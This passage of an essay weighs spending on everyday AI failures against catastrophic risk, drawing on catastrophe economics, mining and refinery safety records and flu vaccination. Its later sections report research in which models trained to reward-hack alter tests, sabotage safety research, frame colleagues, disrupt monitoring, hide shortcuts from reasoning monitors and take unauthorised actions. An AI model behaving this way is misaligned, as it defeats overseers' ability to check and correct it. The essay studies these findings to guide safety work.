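Jones, Shulman and Thornley avoid the infinity by putting a finite price on each death. At $10 million a life, the loss of all 330 million Americans would cost $3,300 trillion, which is the most any disaster in the United States could cost in lives. The answer then depends on the price chosen, just as it depended under the Kelly rule on the value assumed to remain after ruin. The theorem is still a useful warning that when the worst outcomes dominate a calculation, the result may depend mostly on the limit the analyst set on them.

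### Several catastrophes at once

Each of these estimates values one danger, or one group of dangers, by itself. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* why a government can't evaluate every danger this way and pay to avert each one that appears worth the cost.

In their example, two catastrophes are certain to happen at a future date unless society prevents them, and each would halve consumption. Society would give up 40% of its consumption, both now and at that date, to prevent either one. Preventing each costs 35%, so each project passes a cost-benefit test on its own. But society would give up only 60% to prevent both, because people who have already made a large sacrifice find the next one more painful. After the first project, the second is worth 33% of the remaining consumption but costs 35% of it. The best choice is therefore to prevent one catastrophe and accept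 the other.

Ranking the dangers and starting with the worst can also fail. Martin and Pindyck describe three catastrophes, and preventing the first has by far the largest benefit relative to its cost. If society could prevent only one, it should choose the first. Since it can prevent more than one, it should prevent only the second and third. They also applied their method to seven real dangers, including a virus, nuclear terrorism and floods. According to Mapping Ignorance's *Which catastrophes should be averted?*, the best set to prevent depends in a complicated way on people's patience and aversion to risk.

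Other dangers can raise or lower the value of preventing ruin from AI. In Martin and Pindyck's example, people would pay only 33% to prevent one catastrophe if the other did not exist, because they would be richer and need the protection less. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, a separate risk of extinction lowers the value of protection from AI, as greater impatience would, because people may die of something else. Martin and Pindyck's follow-up, *Averting Catastrophes that Kill*, adds deaths to their model.

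For a regulator with $100 million, adding up separate losses, as the budget model does, is a reasonable approximation because its projects are too small to change how rich the country is. The approximation is much less reasonable for proposals to spend 8% of GDP on AI, since a government would also have to consider pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, and could not afford to spend 8% on each.

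### Money from outside the safety budget

Under a fixed safety budget, putting more into preventing ruin leaves less for everyday failures, but a developer could also take resources from other work. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that gives 50% of its computing power to making models more capable, 45% to serving customers and 5% to safety. The company can do more safety work by taking computing power from customers or from capability research. Slowing capability research gives safety researchers more time before dangerous models arrive, but it also makes customers wait longer for better models.

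In Gan's model, customers give up services equal to 11.5% of what they would have received during the dangerous period, and most of the extra safety work comes early. The probability of catastrophe falls from an assumed 75% to 51%, or from an assumed 25% to 14%. The condition for whether the computing power should come from customer services or capability research is the same at both starting levels, so people who disagree about the size of the danger could still agree on which to cut.

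Gan favours early safety work because knowledge gained early protects against more of the danger still to come. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, similarly recommended that charitable funders spend at least 5% of available capital each year, and up to 35% in some cases. Funders were then spending at most 3%. They stressed that their results rested on their own guesses about, for example, how quickly extra spending loses its effect.

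Neither model separates recoverable harm from ruin, so a developer that followed Gan's advice would still have to decide how to divide its safety work between preventing wrong answers and preventing loss of control.

### Who bears the everyday harm

The budget model treats $1 billion of recoverable harm as the same loss whoever suffers it. Jones similarly models a single representative person, and Shulman and Thornley assume everyone would be equally likely to die in a disaster. *The Economics of p(doom)* discusses planners who care about inequality, including one who cares only about the worst-off person, but leaves inequality out of its calculations.

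Suppose 10 million people with incomes of $40,000 each lose $100 to faulty AI systems, for a total loss of $1 billion. The total is the same if 100,000 people with incomes of $20,000 each lose half their income, perhaps because hiring programs keep rejecting them. With the utility function Jones uses for consumption, the second case is about eight times as bad.

If the regulator multiplied the loss from recoverable harms by eight and left P at 1000, the best split would change from 42/58 to 71/29. But a regulator who uses this method for recoverable harms should also use it for ruin, since ruin takes everything from both poor and rich people. That would raise the weight on ruin too, so the final split could move in either direction.

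Dollar figures may also leave out some victims. Insurance claims and court awards are the easiest way to price everyday failures, but a person who never learns that a program wrongly refused them a loan will not make a claim, and people who can't afford a lawyer may not either. A planner who relies on these figures will then underestimate the expected loss from recoverable harm.

A planner could protect such people by setting a minimum for everyday work before dividing the rest. With P = 1000 and no spillover, reserving half the budget for recoverable harms would raise the total expected loss by only 3%. With P = 10,000, it would raise the total by 67%, and supporters of the minimum would have to explain why fairness justified that much extra risk to everyone.

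## Did fixing small accidents prevent disasters in other fields?

In the budget model, the best split depends partly on the spillover s, which measures how far work on everyday failures changes the risk of ruin. Nobody has measured s for AI, but mines, refineries and health services have kept records of small and large harms for decades. None of their accidents ruined a society, so the records can only show whether preventing small harms also prevented much larger ones.

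Many safety managers have assumed that fixing small accidents prevents disasters. In 1931 the American safety writer Herbert Heinrich published an influential theory based on about 50,000 incidents in insurance records. For every major injury, he counted 29 minor injuries and 300 near misses, meaning incidents that injured nobody. He drew these numbers as a triangle with the major injury at the top, and argued that small and large accidents generally have the same causes.

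### Two claims in one triangle

People use Heinrich's triangle to support two separate claims. One is that small accidents predict large ones, so a workplace with more cut fingers is more likely to have a death. The other is that preventing small accidents prevents large ones.

Small accidents could predict large ones even if preventing the small ones didn't prevent the large ones. A mine with 2,000 workers will probably have more cut fingers and more deaths than a mine with 20, so the number of cut fingers would help predict deaths. But giving everyone gloves would prevent only the cuts.

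*Pyramid Power* (Rebbitt, 2014) says that nobody can check Heinrich's ratio, because his data are lost and his definitions of major and minor injuries are unclear. Later studies found other ratios. Frank Bird and George Germain counted 10 minor injuries and 600 near misses for each major injury. British figures from 1994 show 48 incidents without injury for every reportable injury in food manufacturing, and 3,569 in construction. The exact ratio matters little for prevention, because small accidents can outnumber large ones without being related to them.

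In a widely used textbook, Bird and Germain asserted that preventing minor incidents would reduce serious ones in proportion. The safety specialist Fred Manuele calls this a myth. Paul Difford, who defends Heinrich against Manuele, also doubts the proportional reduction, and thinks Heinrich's real message was that investigators should look for common causes.

### Deaths in American mines

Yorio and Moore (2018) ran the largest test of whether small accidents predict deaths, in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*. They used government records on 27,446 American mines from 2000 to 2012 to check whether incidents at a mine in one year predicted a death there the next year. In 668 cases, a mine had at least one death in a year.

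The table gives the number by which each extra incident multiplied the odds of a death the following year. The right-hand column adjusts for hours worked at the mine and for the other kinds of incident.

| Type of incident | Considered alone | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury causing lost or restricted workdays | 1.10 | 1.01 (could be chance) |
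| Lesser injury needing medical treatment | 1.19 | 1.01 (could be chance) |
| Near miss | 1.08 | 1.02 |

Much of the apparent effect of a disabling injury disappears after the adjustment, probably because large mines have more accidents of every kind. Less severe injuries lose all their predictive power. Some of that loss may be misleading, because injuries rise with hours worked and the analysis can't fully separate their effects.

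Near misses still predicted deaths slightly, though they injured nobody. Mines have to report events such as explosions, unplanned roof falls and fires that burn for more than 30 minutes, but not every stumble. About 75% of the near misses in the study were falls of rock from a roof or a working face. A rockfall that misses everyone one day could kill someone the next, so these near misses plausibly had the same cause as some of the deaths.

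The type of mine is another possible explanation, since the adjustment didn't include it. Sand and gravel mines made up 46% of the mines, and they are usually open pits, which have no roof. A record of roof falls may therefore partly indicate that a mine is underground, and underground mines may be more dangerous for other reasons too.

In a second analysis, Yorio and Moore measured severity by the total workdays a mine lost to injuries. After adjusting for hours worked, mines that lost more than 100 days in a year had 2.7 times the odds of a death the next year, compared with mines that lost none. Mines that lost 16 days or fewer had no higher odds than mines that lost none. This fits the idea that serious injuries are a better warning than trivial ones, but Yorio and Moore chose the groupings after trying several, so the pattern may be less clear than it looks.

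Yorio and Moore studied fatal accidents, not disasters that destroy a whole mine. They recorded only whether anyone died at a mine in a given year, so an explosion that killed dozens would count the same as a rockfall that killed one person. Their conclusion that reducing lesser incidents can help prevent deaths is reasonable for roof falls, but they didn't test it, because they didn't compare mines that worked to prevent minor incidents with similar mines that did not.

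National statistics are a better check on the claim that deaths fall in proportion to minor injuries. *Preventing Serious Injuries & Fatalities*, an article from the American Society of Safety Professionals, reports that the rate of nonfatal workplace injuries in the United States fell by 51% over 15 years, while the death rate fell by 25.5%. Over the last ten of those years, the rates fell by 34% and 12.5%. Prevention may have helped reduce both, but they clearly did not fall in proportion. Poor reporting of minor injuries could also explain part of the gap, as some of the researchers Rebbitt cites believe.

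### The explosion at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City were restarting a unit that raises the octane of petrol. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) found that the workers left a drain valve closed for more than three hours while liquid flowed into a tower. The liquid, normally 6.5 feet deep, reached 158 feet, but a faulty gauge showed less than nine feet and falling, and an alarm for high liquid levels failed.

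The liquid overflowed into a drum that vented straight into the air. About 7,600 gallons came out of the top in under two minutes, and an idling truck ignited the vapour. The explosion killed 15 people in or near work trailers and injured 180.

BP's injury rates had been better than the industry average and were improving. On the Chemical Safety Board's recommendation, BP set up an independent panel, led by former Secretary of State James Baker, to examine safety at its five American refineries. The panel found that executives had taken the falling injury rates as proof that the refineries were controlling the risk of fires and explosions, which gave them "a false sense of confidence" (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007).

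The panel criticised BP for concentrating almost entirely on injuries to individual workers and setting no comparable targets for preventing explosions. It did not fault the effort to prevent everyday injuries itself. Driving accounted for 70% of the deaths among BP's employees and contractors in 2003, so BP had good reason to work on road safety.

| | Slip or fall | Refinery explosion |
|---|---|---|
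| **Source of danger** | Something close to one worker | A complex plant full of flammable material |
| **Protection** | Training, machine guards, protective equipment | Many layers, including alarms, inspections, procedures and good design |
| **Useful measures** | Injuries per hour worked | Overdue inspections, leaks, failed alarms |

Injury rates are useful for managing slips because slips are common. Major explosions are too rare, and their causes too varied, for past explosions to give much warning of the next one. The panel therefore wanted BP to track measures that can worsen before an accident, such as the share of equipment overdue for inspection. These measures are imperfect because equipment can fail soon after passing inspection.

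Heinrich's idea of a common cause may still be partly right. The panel thought most accidents of both kinds come from weaknesses in how a company manages safety. But a company can reduce slips with better shoes and more training without correcting those weaknesses. The Chemical Safety Board found that BP's improvements at Texas City from 2002 to 2005 were largely aimed at slips, falls and vehicle accidents, while its control of explosion risks got worse.

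Better warnings were available. A 2002 BP study of the refinery raised serious concerns about a possible major accident. In 2004, the refinery had a $30 million fire and two other accidents that killed three people. A legally required study of the tower's pressure-relief system was 13 years overdue.

Texas City shows that a company can have good injury rates and still be close to a disaster, but not how often this happens. Investigators studied the refinery because it exploded, and nobody did the same for refineries with equally good injury rates that did not explode. BP had also cut budgets deeply, so the case doesn't establish that injury prevention took money from explosion prevention.

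Still, it was not an isolated case. In 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people. In its report on that accident, quoted in Insurance Journal (2012), the Chemical Safety Board said several of its past investigations had found companies watching injury rates while virtually overlooking the barriers that prevent dangerous releases. The Department of Energy (2007) circulated the BP panel's findings to its own sites and said those sites had faced conditions similar to those that led to the explosion that the panel had investigated.

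### When near misses teach and when they reassure

Texas City also had near misses that resembled the eventual disaster much more than any slip did. The same drum had released flammable vapour in eight earlier incidents, and the refinery had investigated only three of them. Almost every startup of the unit since 2000 had involved unusually high liquid levels or pressures and departures from the written procedure, and BP investigated none of them. The refinery also never completed a review of the drum system that was proposed after two serious incidents in 1994.

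A near miss can make people less careful if they pay more attention to the good outcome than to what went wrong. Workers who shut off the flow when an alarm sounds have some reason to trust the alarm, but if leaking vapour doesn't ignite only because no engine is running nearby, they have just been lucky. The Chemical Safety Board found that people at Texas City came to accept departures from the startup procedure as normal.

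Eight releases without a disaster on the scale of the 2005 explosion were weak evidence of safety. They are compatible with up to a 31% chance of disaster per release, by the method used earlier for days without ruin. This is only a rough guide because the releases were not identical or independent, but a manager should have found the releases alarming.

Managers can learn from a near miss only if someone reports it. In a 2006 survey, the BP panel asked workers whether managers cared more about correcting the hazard than about assigning blame after an incident or near miss. At the Cherry Point refinery in Washington State, 7% of operators said no, compared with 46% at Texas City. Some workers at Texas City also told the panel that people didn't report incidents because they feared punishment or expected nothing to change.

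A low count of near misses can mean that a site is safe or that its workers are afraid to report them. Rebbitt suggests comparing the number of near-miss and hazard reports with the number of injuries and damaging accidents. A site with many injuries but few near-miss reports probably has a reporting problem. A rise in reports after managers promise not to punish anyone may be good news, because it can mean that workers are less afraid to report.

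### Seasonal vaccines and the 2009 influenza pandemic

Seasonal flu vaccination is better evidence that routine work can prepare people for a larger emergency. Countries with a seasonal program already have staff who know how to approve a flu vaccine, keep it cold, decide who gets it first and watch for side effects. A pandemic vaccine requires the same work, but faster and for more people.

In *Does having a seasonal influenza program facilitate pandemic preparedness?*, Porter, Goldin and colleagues studied 97 mostly poorer countries to which the World Health Organization offered donated vaccine during the 2009 pandemic. To receive the vaccine, a country had to request it, sign an agreement and submit a distribution plan. Before the pandemic, 23 of them had included influenza vaccine in their national immunisation schedules.

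Porter and colleagues measured how quickly the countries submitted plans and received vaccine, and reported the results as hazard ratios. (In this kind of statistics, a "hazard" is the rate at which any event happens, including a welcome one.) After adjusting for income and the order in which the organization planned to supply countries, they found:

- **submitting a plan:** a hazard ratio of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.1 to 3.7
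- **receiving vaccine:** a hazard ratio of 2.4, with an interval of 1.4 to 4.1

Among countries still waiting for vaccine at any given time, those with a seasonal program were about 2.4 times as likely to receive it soon as those without one. The difference was mainly in speed. Eventually, 87% of the countries with a program received vaccine, compared with 77% of the others, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

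The programs seem to have helped by reducing regulatory delays. Among countries with data, 6 of the 21 with a seasonal program had trouble licensing or importing the pandemic vaccine, compared with 41 of the 63 without one. Common reasons for delay included unfamiliarity with influenza vaccine and a lack of procedures for emergency approval.

Countries with a seasonal program also differed in other ways that might have made them faster. Only 2 of the 40 low-income countries had one, compared with 6 of the 12 richest. The adjustment used only three broad income groups, so it may not have removed the whole effect of wealth or a competent civil service. Some governments hesitated to accept liability for a new vaccine, and Porter and colleagues had no data to adjust for this. Countries that bought pandemic vaccine themselves were more likely to have a seasonal program, but purchase data were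 missing for 60 of the 97 countries.

Porter and colleagues also looked at programs that vaccinate children against Hib, a bacterium that can cause meningitis. In a preliminary analysis, countries with a Hib program were no quicker than others to submit plans or receive influenza vaccine. If good administration were the whole explanation, the Hib programs should probably have shown a similar link. The data were limited, so this is only weak evidence that something else was involved.

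The study also does not show that seasonal programs saved lives in the pandemic, because Porter and colleagues could not test whether countries with a program used more of their vaccine or protected more people. Countries used 83% of the vaccine that arrived in the earliest period and only 48% of what arrived after the pandemic ended, so earlier delivery probably helped. But practice at distributing vaccine could not help countries before they had any, and the organization had none to send until more than seven months after it declared a pandemic. All of it arrived after the first global peak of disease.

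*Will Routine Annual Influenza Prevention and Control Systems Serve the United States* (2009) reached a similar view, calling routine U.S. flu systems "necessary but not sufficient" for managing a pandemic. It recommended learning more from the problems of each ordinary flu season, such as vaccine shortages.

### Which routine work carries over?

These cases suggest that routine work helps against a larger harm if it removes a cause of that harm, or if responding to that harm would require the same staff, equipment and procedures. Supporting a mine roof could prevent both near misses and deaths. Running a seasonal vaccine program gives officials practice in the tasks a pandemic requires. Road safety training at BP neither removed a cause of explosions nor prepared staff to respond to them. A proper investigation of the earlier vapour releases could have led BP to replace the drum.

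The pattern comes from these cases, so they can't also be used to test it. A fair test would have some workplaces fix near misses that could have killed people, while similar workplaces fixed an equal number of minor problems. It would need a great many workplaces, because deaths are rare even in mines, and nobody could run such a test for ruinous harms.

If the pattern holds for AI, a well-practised procedure for withdrawing a faulty model should help with both everyday and severe failures. Correcting a chatbot's mistakes about history should help only with everyday failures, unless those mistakes share a cause with more dangerous behaviour. A single value of s for all everyday work would then mislead, because some projects would have a large spillover and others none.

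### Ranking incidents by how bad they could have been

Some companies now rank incidents by how bad they could have been as well as by the harm they did. In an example from the ASSP article, one worker broke a foot stepping on a rock in a car park, and another broke a foot when a forklift ran over it. Both injuries look the same in an official log, but only the forklift accident could easily have killed someone.

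The ASSP research used data from seven multinational companies with about a million workers. Reviewers read each incident report and judged whether the same situation, if repeated, could realistically kill or seriously injure someone. They agreed with one another more than 90% of the time. On average, 21% of the reported cases met this test, ranging from 10% to 36% across companies.

The reviewers then compared the causes of 55 incidents that had killed or seriously injured someone, or could have, with the causes of 35 incidents that could not have. Failures in life-saving rules and programs explained 42% of the dangerous incidents and none of the others. Other human factors explained 11% of the dangerous incidents and 74% of the rest. They concluded that work on the less dangerous 79% of incidents was unlikely to prevent deaths.

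That conclusion may be too strong, because the reviewers judged both the danger and the cause from the same written reports. A report of an unsafe scaffold would suggest that someone could have died and also point to a failure in the rules for working at height. Some of the difference in causes may therefore come from how the reviewers sorted the incidents. The researchers also left out explosions and other accidents that killed several people at once, so they did not test the method on disasters.

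Ranking incidents by potential severity can still help a manager divide limited time. Suppose a company has 1,000 incidents a year and 2,000 hours to investigate them. Splitting the time equally gives each incident two hours. If the company instead spends eight hours on each of the 210 most dangerous, it still has about 24 minutes for each of the others. It can do this without knowing the probability of a disaster, but it needs people who can recognise how one might happen.

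How reviewers ranked the Medicare portal breach would depend on which worse outcomes they considered realistic. Safety inspectors know from experience that forklifts kill people, but nobody has seen an AI agent cause a ruinous loss, so reviewers could disagree widely about how close an incident came to one. They could also miss an unfamiliar danger, as happened at Texas City, where managers put work trailers close to the drum and nobody questioned it.

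The method also works poorly for harms that build up slowly, such as the loss of human skill, because reviewers judge each incident separately and would give every one the lowest rating.

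## Do small and severe AI failures share causes?

AI researchers can train two copies of a model on the same tasks, let only one learn a minor kind of cheating, and then test both for more dangerous behaviour. If the cheating copy behaves more dangerously, preventing the cheating might also prevent the dangerous behaviour, and the spillover s would be positive for that kind of work. Nobody can run a comparable experiment on mines, because it would mean letting one of two identical mines develop careless habits and comparing the deaths.

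Most of these experiments concern reward hacking, in which a model gains reward in training through a shortcut that its trainers did not intend. Suppose a developer asks a model to write a program that sorts names, and rewards it whenever the program passes ten automatic tests. The model can write a program that sorts any list of names, but it can also alter the tests so that they always pass, or write the ten expected answers into the program. All three methods earn the same reward, so training reinforces whichever one the model uses, even though the two shortcuts can produce programs that fail on other lists.

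Society can easily recover from a faulty sorting program, but this kind of failure is common. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings, five of them unrelated to programming, in which a model could score highly by doing something unintended. Every model they tested took the unintended route at a non-negligible rate in most of the settings, Grok 4 most often and Claude models least often.

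### From cheating on code to sabotage

In November 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, the best-known evidence that cheating can spread into something worse. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, describe the main version of the experiment:

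1. Start with a model that has learned to predict text but has not yet learned to act as an assistant.
2. Train it on invented articles, blog posts and research papers that describe ways to cheat on coding tests.
3. Give it a short course of training on examples of coding work.
4. Use reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training, where those ways of cheating work.
5. Test the model on six kinds of misbehaviour that the coding tasks never rewarded.

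Models that learned to cheat on the coding tasks also began misbehaving elsewhere. In 12% of instances, they sabotaged safety research they were supposed to help with. This sabotage could indirectly raise the risk of ruin. A company that used such a model to build its monitoring systems would end up with weaker monitoring, and might not discover the weakness until it needed those systems.

The main caveat is that Anthropic taught the model about the shortcuts first. The documents might have given it the idea that AI systems cheat, along with whatever else its training text associates with cheating. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues found that documents discussing Claude's tendency to cheat can increase or decrease how much a model cheats, even if they contain no examples of cheating. However, MacDiarmid and colleagues reported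 that the documents alone did not make their model misaligned, and that the misbehaviour appeared only after the model had cheated in training. Golechha and colleagues add that real training text could easily include discussions of reward hacking, and may already do so, which makes the set-up less artificial than it looks.

OpenAI had already run a cleaner comparison, without the documents. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) compared two copies of a model from the o3-mini family trained on the same programming tasks. One copy had a grader that did not detect when the model changed the tests, and by the end of training it was cheating about 80% of the time. The other had a stricter grader and almost never tried to cheat.

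Both copies scored 0% on the main test of misalignment, a set of 44 questions meant to bring out malicious or unethical answers, but they differed on narrower tests. The cheating copy was more likely to answer confidently when a question required a tool it did not have, and more likely to remove a safety check when doing so helped it reach a goal such as making a system faster. Both tendencies grew during its training and shrank in the copy with the strict grader. A third test asked about events too recent for the model to know. Cheating made no clear difference on this test for o3-mini, but it did for a GPT-4o model that OpenAI had trained on 6,000 examples of cheating.

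The OpenAI result is milder than Anthropic's, but it is hard to attribute to anything except grading, because the two o3-mini copies differed only in how strictly their work was graded. The choice of test also mattered, since a developer who used only the 44 questions would have concluded that the cheating was harmless.

### What recurred in the British replication

Outsiders could not repeat Anthropic's experiment exactly because they have no access to Claude's weights or the company's training tasks. Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute rebuilt it with open models, using two sizes of Olmo 3 and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS. They wrote about 70,000 documents describing three ways to cheat. In a separate version, instead of using documents, they described the cheats in the model's instructions and asked it not to use them.

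The cheating recurred in all four models under most training settings when the instructions described the cheats, despite the request not to use them. When only the documents described the cheats, both Olmo models learned to cheat and neither GPT-OSS model did.

The spread to other misbehaviour was much less consistent. It showed up mainly in two of the six tests, which check whether a model will disrupt a monitoring system and whether it will frame a colleague. One of the most misaligned models averaged 12.8% across the six tests, but almost 11 of those points came from framing the colleague, which it did 65% of the time. In most of the other tests it misbehaved no more than a few percent of the time. A copy that went through the same reinforcement learning with the cheats disabled also drifted slightly towards misalignment, so cheating may not explain the whole score. The evidence was firmer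 for the larger Olmo model, whose scores were lower but clearly above those of its comparison copy.

Unlike in Anthropic's study, the documents alone raised the misalignment score in two of the replication's four models, before any reinforcement learning. This strengthens the worry that teaching a model about cheating causes some of the misalignment by itself. The replication also used a stricter judge, which counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed clear ill intent, after the original judging had mistaken gibberish and confusion in small models for malice. Some of the difference between the two studies' results may come from the judging.

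The three studies support a link between small failures and more serious ones, but not a consistent link. Cheating in training made some models more deceptive or more willing to undermine oversight, and left others nearly unchanged. None of the studies measured anything close to a ruinous failure.

### Why cheating might spread

The results may be uneven because a model can learn to cheat in more than one way. It might pick up a habit that applies only to coding tests, such as skipping the difficult ones. Or it might learn more broadly to work out what the grader wants and do that, whatever the user or the developer wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. In one of the paper's examples, someone asked a model for a random odd number, but a stray note in the request mentioned a grader that rewarded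 even numbers, and the model answered 4.

A habit of skipping tests has little reason to spread beyond programming, but a reward-seeking model could misbehave wherever it predicted that misbehaviour would score well. To measure reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of a model on invented documents. In one copy's documents, graders preferred one style of Python code while another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, preferred a second style. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If each copy wrote code in the style that graders preferred in its documents, the gap between the copies would be large.

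The gap tended to grow during a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. It was also much larger in a version of GPT-OSS that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat. On one coding style, the gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. Kimi K2.5, which Redwood had also trained to cheat, changed far less. This fits the idea that cheating becomes a general disposition in some models but stays a narrow habit in others.

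Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to honesty. In one test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The model's honesty depended little on what it believed graders rewarded early in the o3 run, but a great deal by late in the run. Such a model could do well on an honesty test because it guessed that someone was grading honesty, and do badly once it thought the grading had stopped.

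Real incidents give some support to the same explanation. In July and August 2026, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute reported four cases in which Claude models took unauthorised actions on real computer systems or the live internet during tests of hacking ability. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them to poor operational security and two faults in the models, one of them a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. That description would also fit a model that alters a test to get a program accepted, and the OpenAI agent that broke into the Medicare portal. But this diagnosis is early and comes from the company itself, and nobody can rerun the incidents with a model that never learned to cheat.

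### Wrong answers as a cause

Like reward hacking, giving wrong answers is an everyday failure that can spread to other behavior. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on thousands of wrong answers in fields such as health, law and car maintenance. The models became broadly misaligned, which researchers call emergent misalignment because nobody trained for it. When asked for quick ways to make money, one model trained on bad car advice suggested bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training on correct answers in the same fields did not have this effect.

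Wang and colleagues looked for what had changed inside the models by splitting their internal activity into millions of features, many of which people can interpret. One feature, which they named the "toxic persona", was active in every broadly misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made an ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. This is unusually direct evidence of a shared cause, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and observed the effect. The feature was also more active in the GPT-4o model trained to cheat than in its honest counterpart, although both scored 0% on the main test.

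GPT-4o itself wrote these wrong answers deliberately, at the researchers' request. Ordinary mistakes seem much less dangerous. When Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on real human errors, such as faulty solutions to maths problems, misalignment stayed below 1% unless the training also left the model partly incoherent. A chatbot that gets a date wrong is therefore not showing an early sign of malice, and correcting the date probably does nothing about severe risks. A developer has more reason to worry about a large batch of systematically bad answers in its training data.

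### When a visible fix hides the problem

Even if small and severe failures share a cause, treating the failures a developer can see may only partly fix the severe ones. In the Anthropic study, MacDiarmid and colleagues gave the cheating model ordinary safety training using chat conversations. Afterwards it did well on chat-like tests but continued to misbehave when it worked as an agent.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found the same pattern in simpler experiments. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, including one from a person bored on a road trip. When the person was bored on a fishing trip instead, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. Mixing harmful examples with harmless ones confined the bad behaviour to a subject that normal tests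 would be unlikely to cover.

Dubiński and colleagues also tested whether good training could undo bad training. Wang and colleagues had reported that a couple of hundred harmless examples removed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues used 10,000 examples of helpful and honest chat, and the standard questions then produced almost no misaligned answers. But when they asked for answers formatted as code, the rate was about ten times higher, at 0.41%. A tester who knew the right format and asked 200 questions would still have a 44% chance of seeing no misaligned answers. Methods for forecasting rare behaviour could help with the low rate, but only if the test queries included the format that triggers the behaviour.

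A rate of 0.41% is far lower than the rate the insecure code had caused, so the chat training reduced the problem as well as hiding what was left. But a developer might mistake a clean result on the standard questions for proof that nothing remained.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), published by Google in October 2026, describes one of the company's training runs, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, the notes it makes while working towards an answer. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the run, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them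 rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the model had taken 1,000 shortcuts at the start, 112 of them silently. If the signs in its solutions are a good guide to the number of shortcuts, it would have taken 1,260 by the end, about 459 of them silently. Silent shortcuts would have quadrupled, while those it mentioned would have fallen by only a tenth. An engineer who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have seen a steep improvement even though the model was cheating more often. BP's managers made a similar mistake when they relied on injury rates at Texas City.

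Google has some evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning hacking. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. The run was small and did not produce a model that Google sells, and the published figures cover shortcuts, not sabotage or escape. But developers also rely on written reasoning to detect these more serious kinds of misbehaviour, so making it less informative could make them harder to catch. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

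### Three remedies

The most direct remedy is to prevent the hacking. Developers can repair the graders, remove tasks that a model can cheat on, and check training records for shortcuts. When OpenAI trained a copy of o3-mini with a strict grader, the copy neither cheated nor became more deceptive. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) likewise found that misalignment rose when models began to hack, but not in training runs where they never learned to. Preventing hacking reduces both the small failure and the severe one, as Heinrich's followers hoped accident prevention would. But developers train models on many tasks, and a more capable model can find flaws in a grader that its designers missed.

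Developers can also vary safety training by including agentic tasks as well as chat. This worked in the Anthropic study, where training on chat alone had not. The fishing-trip result suggests a limit, since developers can train only on situations they have thought of, and bad behaviour might survive in others.

In the third remedy, called inoculation prompting, the developer tells the model during training that the shortcut is allowed. The idea is that cheating against instructions may teach a model that it is the sort of system that defies people, while cheating with permission gives it no reason to learn that. Similarly, bluffing at poker doesn't make someone more likely to lie to friends, because everyone at the table has agreed to the bluffing.

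MacDiarmid and colleagues found that this substantially reduced the spread of misbehaviour, and Anthropic has used it in training its own models. *Shallow Beliefs* reports that models trained this way scored about as well on misalignment tests as models that had never hacked. The models still hack, though, and in the British replication those told to cheat learned to do it fastest.

A developer that judged its safety work by counting hacks would therefore see no benefit from inoculation and might stop funding it, even if it prevented more sabotage than anything else. The same developer might welcome a penalty on written reasoning because it lowered the number of visible hacks. In the budget model, repairing graders has a positive spillover, while penalising the reasoning could easily have a negative one. Inoculation hardly belongs under everyday work, since it doesn't reduce the everyday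 failure.

Inoculation is not yet dependable. Golechha and colleagues tried several versions of the instruction and got unclear results, and models that had permission to cheat scored worst on the monitoring and framing tests. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that made the wrong answers legitimate. When the same instruction appeared later, 11.6% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if it had been trained on its own answers, and 21.6% if the training answers had come from a different model. Reinforcement learning uses a model's own answers, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to what developers would see.

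The wording of the permission also seems to matter less than where it appears. *Shallow Beliefs* trained models on documents stating that reward hacking is compatible with good behaviour. The models came to express this belief and held to it when someone argued against it, but it did not protect them from becoming misaligned once they started to hack. Putting permission in the instructions for each task worked much better.

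### Which everyday failures share a cause with severe ones?

The table covers five everyday failures and two kinds of severe one. "Shown" means that in an experiment, the same training increased both the everyday failure and behaviour that could contribute to the severe one. "Plausible" means there is a reasonable mechanism but no such experiment among the studies described here. "Unsupported" means these studies offer no good evidence either way.

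| Everyday failure | Loss of control | Biological or cyber misuse |
|---|---|---|
| **Factual errors** | Shown for deliberately wrong training answers; unsupported for ordinary mistakes | Unsupported |
| **Bias** | Unsupported | Unsupported |
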